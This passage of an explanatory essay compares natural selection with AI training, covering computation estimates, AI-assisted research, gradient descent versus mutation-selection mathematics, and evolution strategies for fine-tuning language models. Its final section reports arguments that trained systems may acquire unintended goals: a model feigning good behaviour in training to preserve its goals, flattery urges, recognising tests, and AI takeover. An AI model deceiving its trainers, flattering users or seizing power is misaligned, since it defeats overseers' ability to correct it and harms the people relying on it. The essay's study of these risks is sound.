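| Shulman and Bostrom, published range | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10¹¹ to 6 × 10²⁴ |
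| Ahuja and Schmidt, sunlight at the body's efficiency | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Cotra, neurons only | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Erdil, sunlight at the physical limit | 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Simulating every molecule on Earth | 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10³³ |

By Cotra's estimate, evolution used about 200 trillion times as much computation as the largest known training run. The last row estimates a different quantity. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out, the computation evolution did is different from the computation engineers would need to imitate it.

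### Whether the comparison is fair

The ratio of 200 trillion compares all of evolution with one training run, leaving out the experiments that led to that run. Epoch AI treats a developer's total research computing as a separate quantity from its final runs for this reason. Turing's experimenter would still be far ahead if the experiments were counted. Even if the failed and preliminary runs had used a thousand times as much computation as the final one, the ratio would be about 200 billion.

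The results may not be equivalent either. Current models do better than most people at many tasks, but researchers dispute whether any of them has human-like general intelligence. If none does, the ratio compares the resources evolution used to produce human intelligence with the resources used to train a machine that falls short of it.

Evolution was also not directed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of its selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. A bigger brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, so natural selection often works against it. An experimenter can avoid all of this waste, as Turing expected, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

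The comparison is unfair mainly because engineers can use what evolution has already produced. They can study brains, and Turing modelled his unorganised machines on the infant cortex. If the first neuron arose through extraordinary luck, engineers do not need the same luck, because they can examine existing neurons. They also think with evolved brains.

Language models inherit still more, because they learn from text written by people who had both evolved brains and an education. A model trained on a proof of Pythagoras's theorem does not have to discover it. In Turing's terms, the model's own search starts with the results of the evolutionary and cultural searches. The 5 × 10²⁶ operations are therefore the computation used to get from human writing to a language model. Nobody knows how much it would take to get there from a world without people, which is where evolution started.

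A fairer test of Turing's claim would keep the starting point fixed and measure how quickly experimenters improve their designs. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report, Cotra had expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but estimates from Epoch's data put the gain at about 200%, meaning that developers could get the same result each year with a third of the previous year's computation. At that rate, ten years of better designs would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 59,000. This is good evidence that experimenters improve learning machines quickly, but it does not show how fast blind variation would have improved them from the same start.

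### When the experimenter is partly a machine

Turing expected the experimenter's intelligence to speed up the search. Developers now get some of that intelligence from AI systems, including programme-writing systems that propose their own changes. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

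OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

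All these figures come from companies describing their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. An outside test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they suggest that judging what counts as a good result is harder to automate than running the experiment.

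Doing a large share of the work also need not speed up research much. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, since people have to check what it does. There is a similar gap in software generally. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%.

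If AI had doubled the pace of research, models should eventually improve faster. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Doubling that rate would have meant about 28 points a year, but scores rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch did find that progress had become about 90% faster after April 2024, but this speedup came long before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's research.

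The index measures research speed imperfectly. Much of its steady rise may come from bigger runs instead of better ideas, because computation for the largest language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of the increase in Claude's share came after February 2026, and designs from those months may not yet have reached a released model. The scores are evidence against a doubling that had already lasted a year or more, but they cannot rule out one that began in the summer of 2026.

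## Gradient descent and natural selection compared mathematically

Writers who compare training to natural selection often appeal to mathematics. The formula for one step of gradient descent is short and looks much like the one biologists use for a generation of selection.

### The two update rules

Gradient descent, as described earlier, changes a weight *w* by −*η* times the slope of the loss. If the loss is *w*² and the weight is at 1, the slope is 2. With *η* = 0.025, the weight falls by 0.05, to 0.95.

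The evolutionary formula comes from the biologist Russell Lande, who published it for a single trait in 1976 and for several traits at once in 1979. It predicts how the average of a measurable trait, such as beak length, changes in one generation:

change in mean trait = genetic variance × slope of ln(mean fitness)

Genetic variance measures how much of the trait's variation parents pass on to their offspring. The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the population's mean fitness rises as the mean trait increases.

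Suppose some birds have a mean beak length of 10 mm and a genetic variance of 1 mm², and that a mean of 12 mm would suit them best. Let the logarithm of mean fitness be −(*m* − 12)²/40, where *m* is the mean length in millimetres. At 10 mm the slope is (12 − 10)/20 = 0.1 per millimetre. Multiplying this by the variance gives a rise in the mean of 0.1 mm in the first generation, and the same calculation gives 0.095 mm in the next. The steps shrink as the mean nears its best value, as they do when gradient descent adjusts a weight.

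If we define the loss as minus the logarithm of mean fitness, Lande's equation is gradient descent with the genetic variance in place of *η*. It is also another form of the breeders' formula for the farm foxes, heritability times the lead of the chosen parents. Lande's derivation makes several assumptions:

- The trait follows a bell curve, as traits tend to do when many genes each have a small effect.
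- Generations do not overlap.
- The population is large enough to ignore chance.
- The fitness of a given beak length does not depend on how many other birds have it.
- For predictions over many generations, the genetic variance stays roughly constant, so mutation has to replace the variation that selection uses up.

With several traits, the equation also includes genetic covariances, which measure how strongly traits are inherited together. If two traits each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, a slope of 0.1 on the first trait alone changes the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.05. Selection for tameness could change a fox's ears in this way. Plain gradient descent has no covariance term, so a weight whose slope is zero doesn't change.

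### Keeping the mutations that help

Lande's equation starts from a population that already varies, but the resemblance also appears with one network and random mutations. Take the loss *w*² at *w* = 1 again, and let a mutation add or subtract 0.1 with equal chance. We keep the mutation if it subtracts, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0.81, and discard it if it adds, which raises the loss to 1.21. The average change is half of −0.1, or −0.05, which equals the gradient step above, even though we didn't calculate a slope.

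The two agree here only because *η* was chosen so that they would. At *w* = 2, the gradient step doubles to −0.1, while the mutations still average −0.05, because strict selection depends only on the direction of the slope, not its steepness.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a general version that also covers a more lenient kind of selection. Their procedure is:

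1. Add a random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*.
2. If the loss does not rise, keep the mutation.
3. If the loss rises by an amount *Δ*, keep the mutation with probability e^(−*βΔ*), and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat.

A large *β* makes selection strict. For any finite *β* and very small mutations, the average change in a weight is

−(*βσ*²/2) × slope

This is gradient descent with *η* = *βσ*²/2. If the procedure never accepts a harmful mutation, the weights instead move an average of *σ*/√(2π) straight down the slope, regardless of its steepness.

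The toy case comes close to the first formula even with mutations of ±0.1. With *β* = 1, the harmful mutation at *w* = 1 raises the loss by 0.21 and survives with probability 0.81. The average change in *w* is −0.0095, while the formula gives −0.01. At *w* = 2, the average change is −0.017, while the formula gives −0.02, so the average step now grows with the slope. In nature, too, a harmful mutation sometimes spreads by luck, especially in a small population.

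The equivalence holds for the average of many runs. In a single run with these numbers, a typical mutation moves the weight by 0.1, ten times the average drift. But the drift adds up, while the random movements partly cancel. On a constant slope, both would amount to about 1 after 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps the drift would be 100 and the random part about 10.

Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof from a 1990s physics result about particles. The proof applies to networks of any architecture and does not require a population. In their simulations, the match also held for mutations of a realistic size, in both shallow and deep networks. The proof does not cover mutations that change the architecture or populations whose members exchange material.

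### Conditions and objections

In a simple model of reproduction, a parent produces one exact copy and one mutant, and the fitter of the two is more likely to become the next parent. If six conditions hold, the lineage similarly moves up the slope of fitness on average.

| Condition | In nature |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule turns each genome into a fitness score | Fitness also depends on climate, predators and rivals, which change |
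| The genome is a fixed list of continuous numbers | DNA is a string of four letters, and its length can change |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Some mutations are more common than others |
| Mutations are vanishingly small | Changing one letter can disable a protein |
| One mutation spreads or dies out before the next appears | Many variants usually compete at once |
| Lineages do not exchange genes | Sexual species mix their genes every generation |

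Thorough mixing can replace the last two conditions. If every mutation is eventually combined with every other, each one spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness, and the lineage follows the slope even when many mutations are circulating. But this version doesn't allow one species to split into two.

The noise in this model differs from the noise in training. At each step, developers usually estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples. Suppose two weights have an average slope of zero, but every example pushes both up or both down. Each batch then moves the two weights together, whereas random mutations would move them in opposite directions as often as in the same direction. The two processes can therefore take different paths even when their average changes are the same, and the path can affect which of many low-loss networks training ends up with.

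Another objection, that selection takes steps of the wrong size, applies to strict selection, which ignores steepness, but not to the lenient rule of Whitelam and colleagues, which has a constant *η*. Developers rarely use plain gradient descent anyway. To train language models, they use methods that adjust the step for each weight according to its past slopes and take much larger steps than the proofs allow.

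A more serious problem is that almost any rule that prefers lower losses would give the same result. If mutations are tiny and favour no direction, only the local slope distinguishes one direction from another, so such a rule will follow the slope on average. The equivalence therefore shows that selection and gradient descent both reduce the loss, but not how many trials each needs to do so.

### The cost of not knowing the slope

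With one weight, a random mutation has an even chance of going the right way. With *d* weights, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the slope. If a random step has length 1, its part along the slope is typically about 1/√*d*, or a thousandth for a million weights. Half of these parts point uphill, and strict selection rejects them. Averaged over all attempts, the progress is

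1/√(2π*d*) of a gradient step of the same length

The same figure follows from the result of Whitelam and colleagues, because a mutation that changes every weight with standard deviation *σ* has a total length of about *σ*√*d*. For a million weights, the figure is about 1/2,500.

Random search needs even more computation than this suggests, because nearly all of a random step is perpendicular to the gradient. If the loss is a perfectly round bowl and the network is at distance *R* from the bottom, a gradient step of the right length reaches the bottom at once. A random step of length *R* would almost certainly land higher up the side. To have a reasonable chance of helping, a random step can be only about *R*/√*d* long, and the part of it that points toward the bottom is shorter by another factor of √*d*. Each attempt therefore brings the network closer by a distance of order *R*/*d*. With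 the best step length, the average is about 0.2*R*/*d*, so halving the distance takes about 3.4 million attempts for a million weights.

Calculating a gradient takes only about three times as much work as measuring a loss. The standard method, backpropagation, finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny showed in 2017 that random search on smooth, bowl-like problems usually needs at most about *d* times as many steps as gradient descent, where *d* is the number of parameters being adjusted. John Duchi and colleagues had proved in 2015 that, for a broad class of problems, no method that can only measure losses can do much better. After the same number of steps, even the best such method has an error about √*d* times larger than gradient descent's. Because the error falls with the square root of the number of steps, the method needs about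 *d* times as many steps to reach the same error.

The reason is easiest to see on a slope that doesn't curve. Its gradient consists of *d* numbers, and each measurement of the loss supplies only one, so finding the gradient takes at least *d* measurements if nothing else is known about the slope. But these are worst-case results, which allow for problems in which every direction matters.

### Turing's limit on rewards and punishments

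Turing noticed a related limit in 1950. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, he wrote, the information that reaches the pupil "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied". In modern terms, a signal with two possible values carries at most one bit. Conveying the 10⁹ binary digits that Turing thought the imitation game might need would therefore take at least a billion signals, or about 32 years at one per second. The P-type machine, which he had trained on paper in 1948, learned from such signals. He wanted the child machine to have an "unemotional" channel for orders as well.

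Turing's limit applies to the information the teacher provides, while the factor of *d* applies to what the learner can work out from it. In pretraining, a language model receives the actual next piece of text, which provides up to 17 bits if there are 100,000 possible pieces. Backpropagation then uses the network's known wiring to turn that one answer into a slope for every weight. Training can therefore adjust all the weights in a billion-weight network, even though the answer still provides at most 17 bits.

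Natural selection does worse in both respects. An animal that starves may have made one bad decision among thousands of good ones, and its death does not show which decision or gene was responsible.

### Evolution as a restricted form of learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant turned this restriction into a theory in his 2009 paper "Evolvability". He treats an organism as a function that takes in its circumstances and returns an action. For each environment there is an ideal function, and an organism's performance depends on how often it agrees with the ideal. In each generation, a limited number of mutants live through a limited number of experiences. If some mutants do clearly better than their parent, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that does about equally well replaces the parent.

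Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class within a reasonable number of generations. A reasonable number grows like a power of the problem's size, such as *n*², rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. An ordinary learner can examine each experience and work out what it implies, whereas evolution in Valiant's model responds only to total performance. Every evolvable class is therefore learnable, but some learnable classes are not evolvable.

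Parity functions are his example of the difference. Some switches in a row of *n* matter, but the learner isn't told which. The right answer is "odd" if an odd number of the switches that matter are on, and "even" otherwise. A learner can treat each example as an equation. If turning on only the first of three switches gives "odd", only the second "even", and only the third "odd", then the first and third switches matter. Slightly more than *n* random examples are usually enough to identify the switches that matter, and a computer can solve the equations quickly.

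Evolution gets no such help, because a nearly correct guess scores no better than a bad one. An organism that counts only the first switch gives the right answer whenever the third is off, which is half the time. Any other wrong choice of switches also scores exactly half. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ possible choices, and performance stays at half until a mutant happens to have the right one. By contrast, Valiant showed that rules like "act if switches 1 and 4 are both on" are evolvable when all settings of the switches are equally likely, since partly correct versions of these rules score better than wholly wrong ones.

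Parity separates evolution from gradient descent less clearly. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient descent also has great trouble with large parities, because the slope of the average loss hardly depends on which switches count. Both methods need a loss that falls gradually as the network gets closer to a solution. Solving the equations does work on parities, and is more like Turing's experimenter reasoning about the cause of a fault.

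### Evolution strategies for language models

A large language model has billions of weights, so a *d*-fold penalty should make random mutation hopeless as a way to train one. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless used it to fine-tune models with up to eight billion weights. They used an evolution strategy, which repeats four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model, and add different random numbers to all the weights of each copy.
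2. Have each copy answer the training questions, and score it.
3. Express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average.
4. Multiply each copy's random changes by its standardised score, average the results over the copies, and add a multiple of that average to the original model.

Poor copies contribute too, since their negative scores reverse their changes. No copy survives to the next round.

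This procedure resembles Lande's equation more closely than gradient descent does. The copies form a bell curve around the original model, and the centre of the curve moves according to how strongly the scores vary with each weight. But each round makes new random changes, so selection never uses up the variation.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use gradient descent to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

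| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods used the same number of training evaluations. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) later found a much smaller advantage in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a newer model of four billion weights on the same puzzle and got 74.5% with GRPO, 75.1% after 100 rounds of the evolution strategy, and 78.6% after 300.

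Even a tie is surprising, but the comparison is with reinforcement learning, not the kind of training used in pretraining. In Countdown, the reward depends on the finished answer and doesn't indicate which of the model's words were good or bad. Gradient descent loses much of its usual advantage when the reward provides so little information.

### Why 30 copies can be enough

Earlier evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) investigated how 30 copies could work for a model with seven billion weights. They found that partway through training, nearly all the mutated copies did worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. Strict selection would have rejected all of these worse copies and stopped.

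An idealised example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model scores 80 and every mutated copy loses 10 points through sideways movement. One copy also gains a point by moving along the slope and another loses a point, so they score 71 and 69. Both are worse than the original, but comparing them still reveals which direction along the slope improves the score. Averaging 30 copies keeps the useful movement and cancels most of the sideways movement. If the final update is on the same scale as the mutations, the model still gains a point along the slope but loses only a third of a point sideways, instead of 10. Using 300 copies would add only another 0.3 points and take ten times the work.

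This fits the measurements of Dailey and colleagues, in which the gain per round levelled off at around 30 copies. When they followed only the best copy's direction, scaled down to the usual step length, the model still improved, but less than with the average. Smaller mutations produced more copies that beat the original but slowed training, because tiny changes in the weights flip individual answers between right and wrong almost at random, which obscures the slope.

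Even after averaging, Dailey and colleagues calculate that the model moves about √(7 × 10⁹ ÷ 30) ≈ 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit of useful movement. That would do great harm in the round bowl, but it does little here because a language model's loss seems to be almost flat in most directions. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which a small number of directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning.

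The bowl calculation can allow for this. If the loss curves in only *r* of the *d* directions, sideways movement in the others does not raise the loss, and the penalty is of order *r*. A model with a million weights but only 100 directions that matter would need about 100 times as many attempts, not a million times. The evolution strategies results are therefore consistent with the formal bounds, which allow for every direction to matter, and are evidence that fine-tuning is a much easier case. A run of 500 rounds with 30 copies each scores 15,000 copies in all, far fewer than the seven billion measurements needed to work out a single gradient from scratch.

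The population can sometimes be smaller still. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved several models with only two copies per round once they stopped standardising the scores. Standardising two different scores always gives +1 and −1, so a lucky difference of one answer counts as much as a large improvement. They also found that right-or-wrong rewards make small populations riskier, because two copies often get the same score and the model then learns nothing from that round.

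The sideways movement does leave traces. Hoy and colleagues found that the evolution strategy moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. The distance matches a random walk, in which the squared distance after *T* rounds is *α*²*dT*/*N*, where *N* is the number of copies and *α* sets the step size. With their settings, 100 rounds give

√(0.00075² × 4 × 10⁹ × 100 ÷ 30) ≈ 87

and they measured 87.28. Biologists know the same effect as genetic drift: in a finite population, a trait's mean wanders at random, by an amount that also shrinks as the population grows.

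This wandering may damage other abilities even if it is harmless for the task. After training on four tasks in a row, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but risen to 78.3% with GRPO. The rewards did not measure general knowledge, so they could not correct its loss. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

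Small populations have succeeded mainly on models that gradient descent had already pretrained. Dailey and colleagues trained an image classifier from random weights with 16 copies, but the classifier had only 60,000 weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining a language model entirely by evolution strategies was feasible only with large populations. The *d*-fold penalty therefore seems to shrink greatly once a model has learned most of what it needs, but there is much less evidence that it shrinks before then.

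## The argument from human evolution to AI systems with unintended goals

Turing drew no conclusion from evolution about what goals an educated machine would have. In his 1950 paper, he discussed how to reward a child machine and judge its learning, but not whether it would keep behaving as its teacher liked after the lessons ended. In a 1951 talk, he said we should expect machines to take control at some stage. His reason was that they would outstrip our abilities, not that education would give them the wrong goals.

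Later writers did draw a conclusion about goals. They argue that natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, but humans came to want other things, so trained AI systems may also come to want something their developers did not intend. Here, a system "wants" something if it steers towards it in varied circumstances, whether or not it has feelings.

### How the argument developed

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the biological half of the argument in two essays of November 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* argues, following the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, that people carry out behaviour that helped their ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it still does. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to scarce and valuable food, but it now leads people to ice cream, although many of them already eat too much. Yudkowsky compares such adaptations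 to a screwdriver, whose purpose exists in the designer's mind and not in the tool.

His other essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, explains why selection did not produce people who care only about reproduction. Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could plan far ahead. An animal cannot work out that eating fruit in autumn builds the fat it needs to survive the winter and mate in spring, but it will eat the fruit anyway if it tastes good. Selection therefore produced many rewards for immediate outcomes that tended to lead to offspring.

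When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get these existing rewards. This took a fairly small change to their brains. Replacing all the rewards with a single desire for descendants would have meant redesigning much of the brain at once, and selection works by small changes.

Neither essay is about AI. Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to machines in "Magical Categories" (August 2008), where he criticised a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building their values on what they had learned. Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained on pictures of smiling people might learn to value anything shaped like a smile and, if it became powerful enough, fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The training pictures could not rule this out, because none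 of them showed a microscopic smiley face.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. By this definition, a person making plans is an optimiser, but a plant is not, because it only carries out responses that selection has favoured. Just as evolution produced people, gradient descent might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. The network's objective might differ from the loss, and they call the task of making the two match "inner alignment".

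Hubinger and colleagues also described a case that would be hard to detect. A system that has a different goal and recognizes that it is in training might perform well deliberately so that training doesn't change its goal. They used human evolution as an illustration and left open how often training would produce such systems.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the comparison central to the fourth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, uses squirrels as an example. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so squirrels now have an urge to hide nuts, which they can follow without any idea of winter. A few studies found that they fail to recover 70% or more of what they hide. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking why a gap between what a species enjoys and what is good for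 it matters more when the species has technology. The gap was small for our ancestors, but it became large once people could manufacture Oreos.

### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion in two parts:

1. Natural selection favoured only one thing in our ancestors, inclusive fitness.
2. Humans nevertheless came to want other things, and they pursue them even at the expense of fitness.
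3. Gradient descent, like natural selection, keeps whatever improves outward results. It does not write a goal into the system.
4. A trained system may therefore want something other than what its developers trained it for, and this may show only in new conditions.

Inclusive fitness measures how well an organism passes on its genes, both by having offspring and by helping relatives reproduce. You share half of your variable genes with your child and, on average, a quarter with your sister's child. So helping your sister raise two children she would not otherwise have had counts as much as having one more child yourself.

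### Whether selection has a goal

The critical essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that natural selection has no intentions, so it seems odd to say humans failed to meet its goal. But the essay accepts that one can restate the premise without a goal by treating fitness as something like a loss function. Like natural selection, gradient descent has no intentions, and the argument depends only on a process that keeps some variants and drops others by a consistent measure.

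Yudkowsky and Soares observe that most people care about friendship and family but not about their genes. The essay's better objection is that selection does not favour copies of a molecule as such. An animal could carry extra copies of its DNA in every cell without being any fitter, because fitness depends on offspring that inherit its traits. Many people do want children who take after them, so they are closer to wanting fitness than their indifference to DNA suggests.

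Another objection is that selection did not favour a single thing. In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist argues that selection favoured mating, hunting, finding allies and avoiding disease. Humans want sex, food and friends, so on this description they want roughly what selection favoured. A reply to the post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* concedes that calling fitness "the objective" is "somewhat sloppy shorthand" but maintains that natural selection is a reasonable analogy.

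The second description helps the optimist less than it seems to. In our ancestors' conditions, "selection favoured sex" and "selection favoured offspring" both fitted the history, because sex led to offspring. When contraception let people have sex without having offspring, they still desired sex. The history itself did not make either description the correct one. A developer does have a correct description in mind, but the record of what training rewarded may fit several others equally well.

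### Whether humans turned out differently

Yudkowsky and Soares use sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, as an example of a human desire diverging from its evolutionary function. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that sugar is the bigger problem in a rich country, since obesity harms health and fertility. Sucralose may therefore help people reproduce.

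This is a fair criticism of the example but not of the premise, which is about what people want. People use sucralose because they like sweet things and do not want to gain weight, whatever it does to their fertility. Contraception is a clearer case because its purpose is to prevent offspring. Sperm banks are clearer still, because a man who cared only about passing on his genes would donate as often as the clinics allowed, and few men want to. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares claims that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value, which is hard to deny. He also argues, more controversially, that if an AI's goals included goodness in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

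Another objection is that humans are very successful by evolutionary standards, with more than eight billion alive. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, Katja Grace interprets selection broadly, as favouring whatever tends to exist and persist. She thinks humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading through space, even though our urges evolved for much simpler conditions.

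A reply to her post points out that natural selection acts on relative fitness, not on the success of a species. Suppose there are 100 individuals of type A and 100 of type B, all of which reproduce by copying themselves. Every A leaves three offspring and every B leaves two.

| Generation | Number of A | Number of B | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 40% |
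| 10 | 5,904,900 | 102,400 | 1.7% |

By the tenth generation, B is a thousand times as numerous as at the start, but selection has reduced its share of the population to almost zero. The human population can therefore be large even if a great many people choose to have fewer children than they could.

Another reply to Grace is that staying alive and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a species with many different goals will tend to do both. Honesty and consideration for others, which developers want, are not useful for such a wide range of goals. Human survival is therefore weak evidence that a trained system would acquire these traits.

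*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that a stronger desire for children might have produced a smaller population. Curiosity and ambition helped build industrial civilisation, which led to a population explosion. Ancestors who thought only of reproduction might have stayed hunter-gatherers. A commenter answered that nobody could measure this, whereas anyone can see that people now have far fewer children than they could.

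The objection may well be true of the past, and it implies that an AI system with unintended drives could serve its developers better, for a long time, than one that aimed directly at its task. But the curious ancestors still pursued their curiosity for its own sake, so if curiosity stopped leading to descendants, nothing about it would make people stop being curious.

### Whether training can aim at the right thing

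The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected in a comment on Soares's post that humans may not want fitness because their ancestors had no concept of it. An animal cannot pursue an aim it cannot represent, and biologists worked out inclusive fitness only in the twentieth century. Selection therefore could never have favoured brains whose rewards led them to value fitness. A language model, by contrast, learns about honesty and human welfare from its training text, so later training can draw on those concepts.

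James Payor replied that our ancestors did have ideas related to fitness, such as having many descendants or a powerful family, and that he values some of these himself. Pope answered that these ideas are not the same as fitness, and that people value them because their ancestors could think of them.

If Pope is right, the human case is weak evidence about a system that has the relevant concept. But the same text gives the model concepts its developers do not want it to aim at. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that "do what is helpful" and "do what makes people call it helpful" fit the same training data. They think training has given current models something like a basic urge to flatter, as squirrels have an urge to hide nuts, and that this urge does the most damage when a user is close to psychosis. They also argue that a model need not share the human traits it learns to predict, since it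 can learn what drunk people say without getting drunk.

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* bases her argument on how much guidance developers can give. Selection provides very little information about what an organism should do, while developers can supply billions of examples of the output they want. Addition is a simple case that supports her. The shortest programme that adds correctly up to some enormous number will probably add correctly beyond it, although countless longer programmes would not. The pessimist accepts this, but the two disagree about whether good conduct is enough like addition for training to carry over to new situations in the same way.

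Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, and they discuss the differences in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. Selection has to fit everything it passes on into a small genome, so it favours simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and a simple way to make an animal look like a good friend is to make it one. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly and can store a huge number of separate patterns, including patterns for when to appear friendly. They argue that this extra capacity makes human-like values less likely in AIs.

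This is speculative, as is the optimist's hope that more examples will settle the matter. Examples constrain a system's behaviour only in the respects that they test. The same was true of the five-state learning machine described earlier, which involved no evolution. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the general point that a low loss does not show how a system achieves it, so nobody can safely predict from the loss alone what the system will do in new conditions.

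### What can happen and what to expect

Human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a system whose goal is something else. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim, that developers should expect this outcome by default and that with a superintelligent system it would kill everyone.

One example cannot show how often something happens. Suppose you have no idea how often such a process produces unintended goals, so you treat every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Your best estimate is 50%. Counting human evolution as one case in which it happened raises the estimate to two thirds. That would be alarming for a technology this powerful, but it is far from certainty. The estimate also assumes that human evolution and AI training are cases of the same kind.

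The book therefore also relies on the claims that some unintended goals will be hard to notice, that others may appear only after a system has reflected on its goals or built new systems of its own, and that corrections may not hold in new conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that if every problem showed up early and had an easy solution, the danger would come only from foolish developers.

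The philosopher William MacAskill disputes these further claims. He points out that developers can test a system in many environments, including ones designed to expose its faults, and can partly examine its inner workings. They can also train against a desire for power, which selection often favors. Paul Christiano's comparison with careful breeding supports similar optimism. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%", and says that he has put it at 1 to 10% himself. He agrees with the book that the risk is real but disagrees with how confident it is.

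Defenders of the stronger conclusion reply that the most important condition is impossible to test. A system might behave differently once it could seize power, and no one can safely give it that opportunity. If the opportunity is simulated, a very capable system may recognise the test. This is a good reason not to treat passing the tests as proof of good behaviour, but it does not show that the untested behaviour would be bad.

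How bad unintended goals would be depends partly on how exact the goals must be. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* supposes that a good future requires getting 100 bits of a system's goals right, which a random draw would do about once in 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ attempts. The optimist doubts that the goals must be so exact, since roughly right goals might still preserve most of what people value. The true odds also depend on how many of those bits training supplies, which nobody knows.

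The optimist also questions how unpredictable the human outcome was. Aliens who studied our ancestors might not have predicted sucralose, but they could probably have foreseen that civilised people would care about sex, sugar and fun, because our ancestors already enjoyed these things. If developers can likewise identify what a system steers towards before its circumstances change, they have some chance of correcting it.

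In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Robin Hanson worries that the argument proves too much, because human values will change over the coming generations even without AI. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares consider such changes minor because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. The comparison gives them reason to say how much change would count as a disaster. But our descendants will inherit human brains and grow up among people, so the book's argument gives less reason to expect their values to become completely alien.

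### Experiments with trained systems

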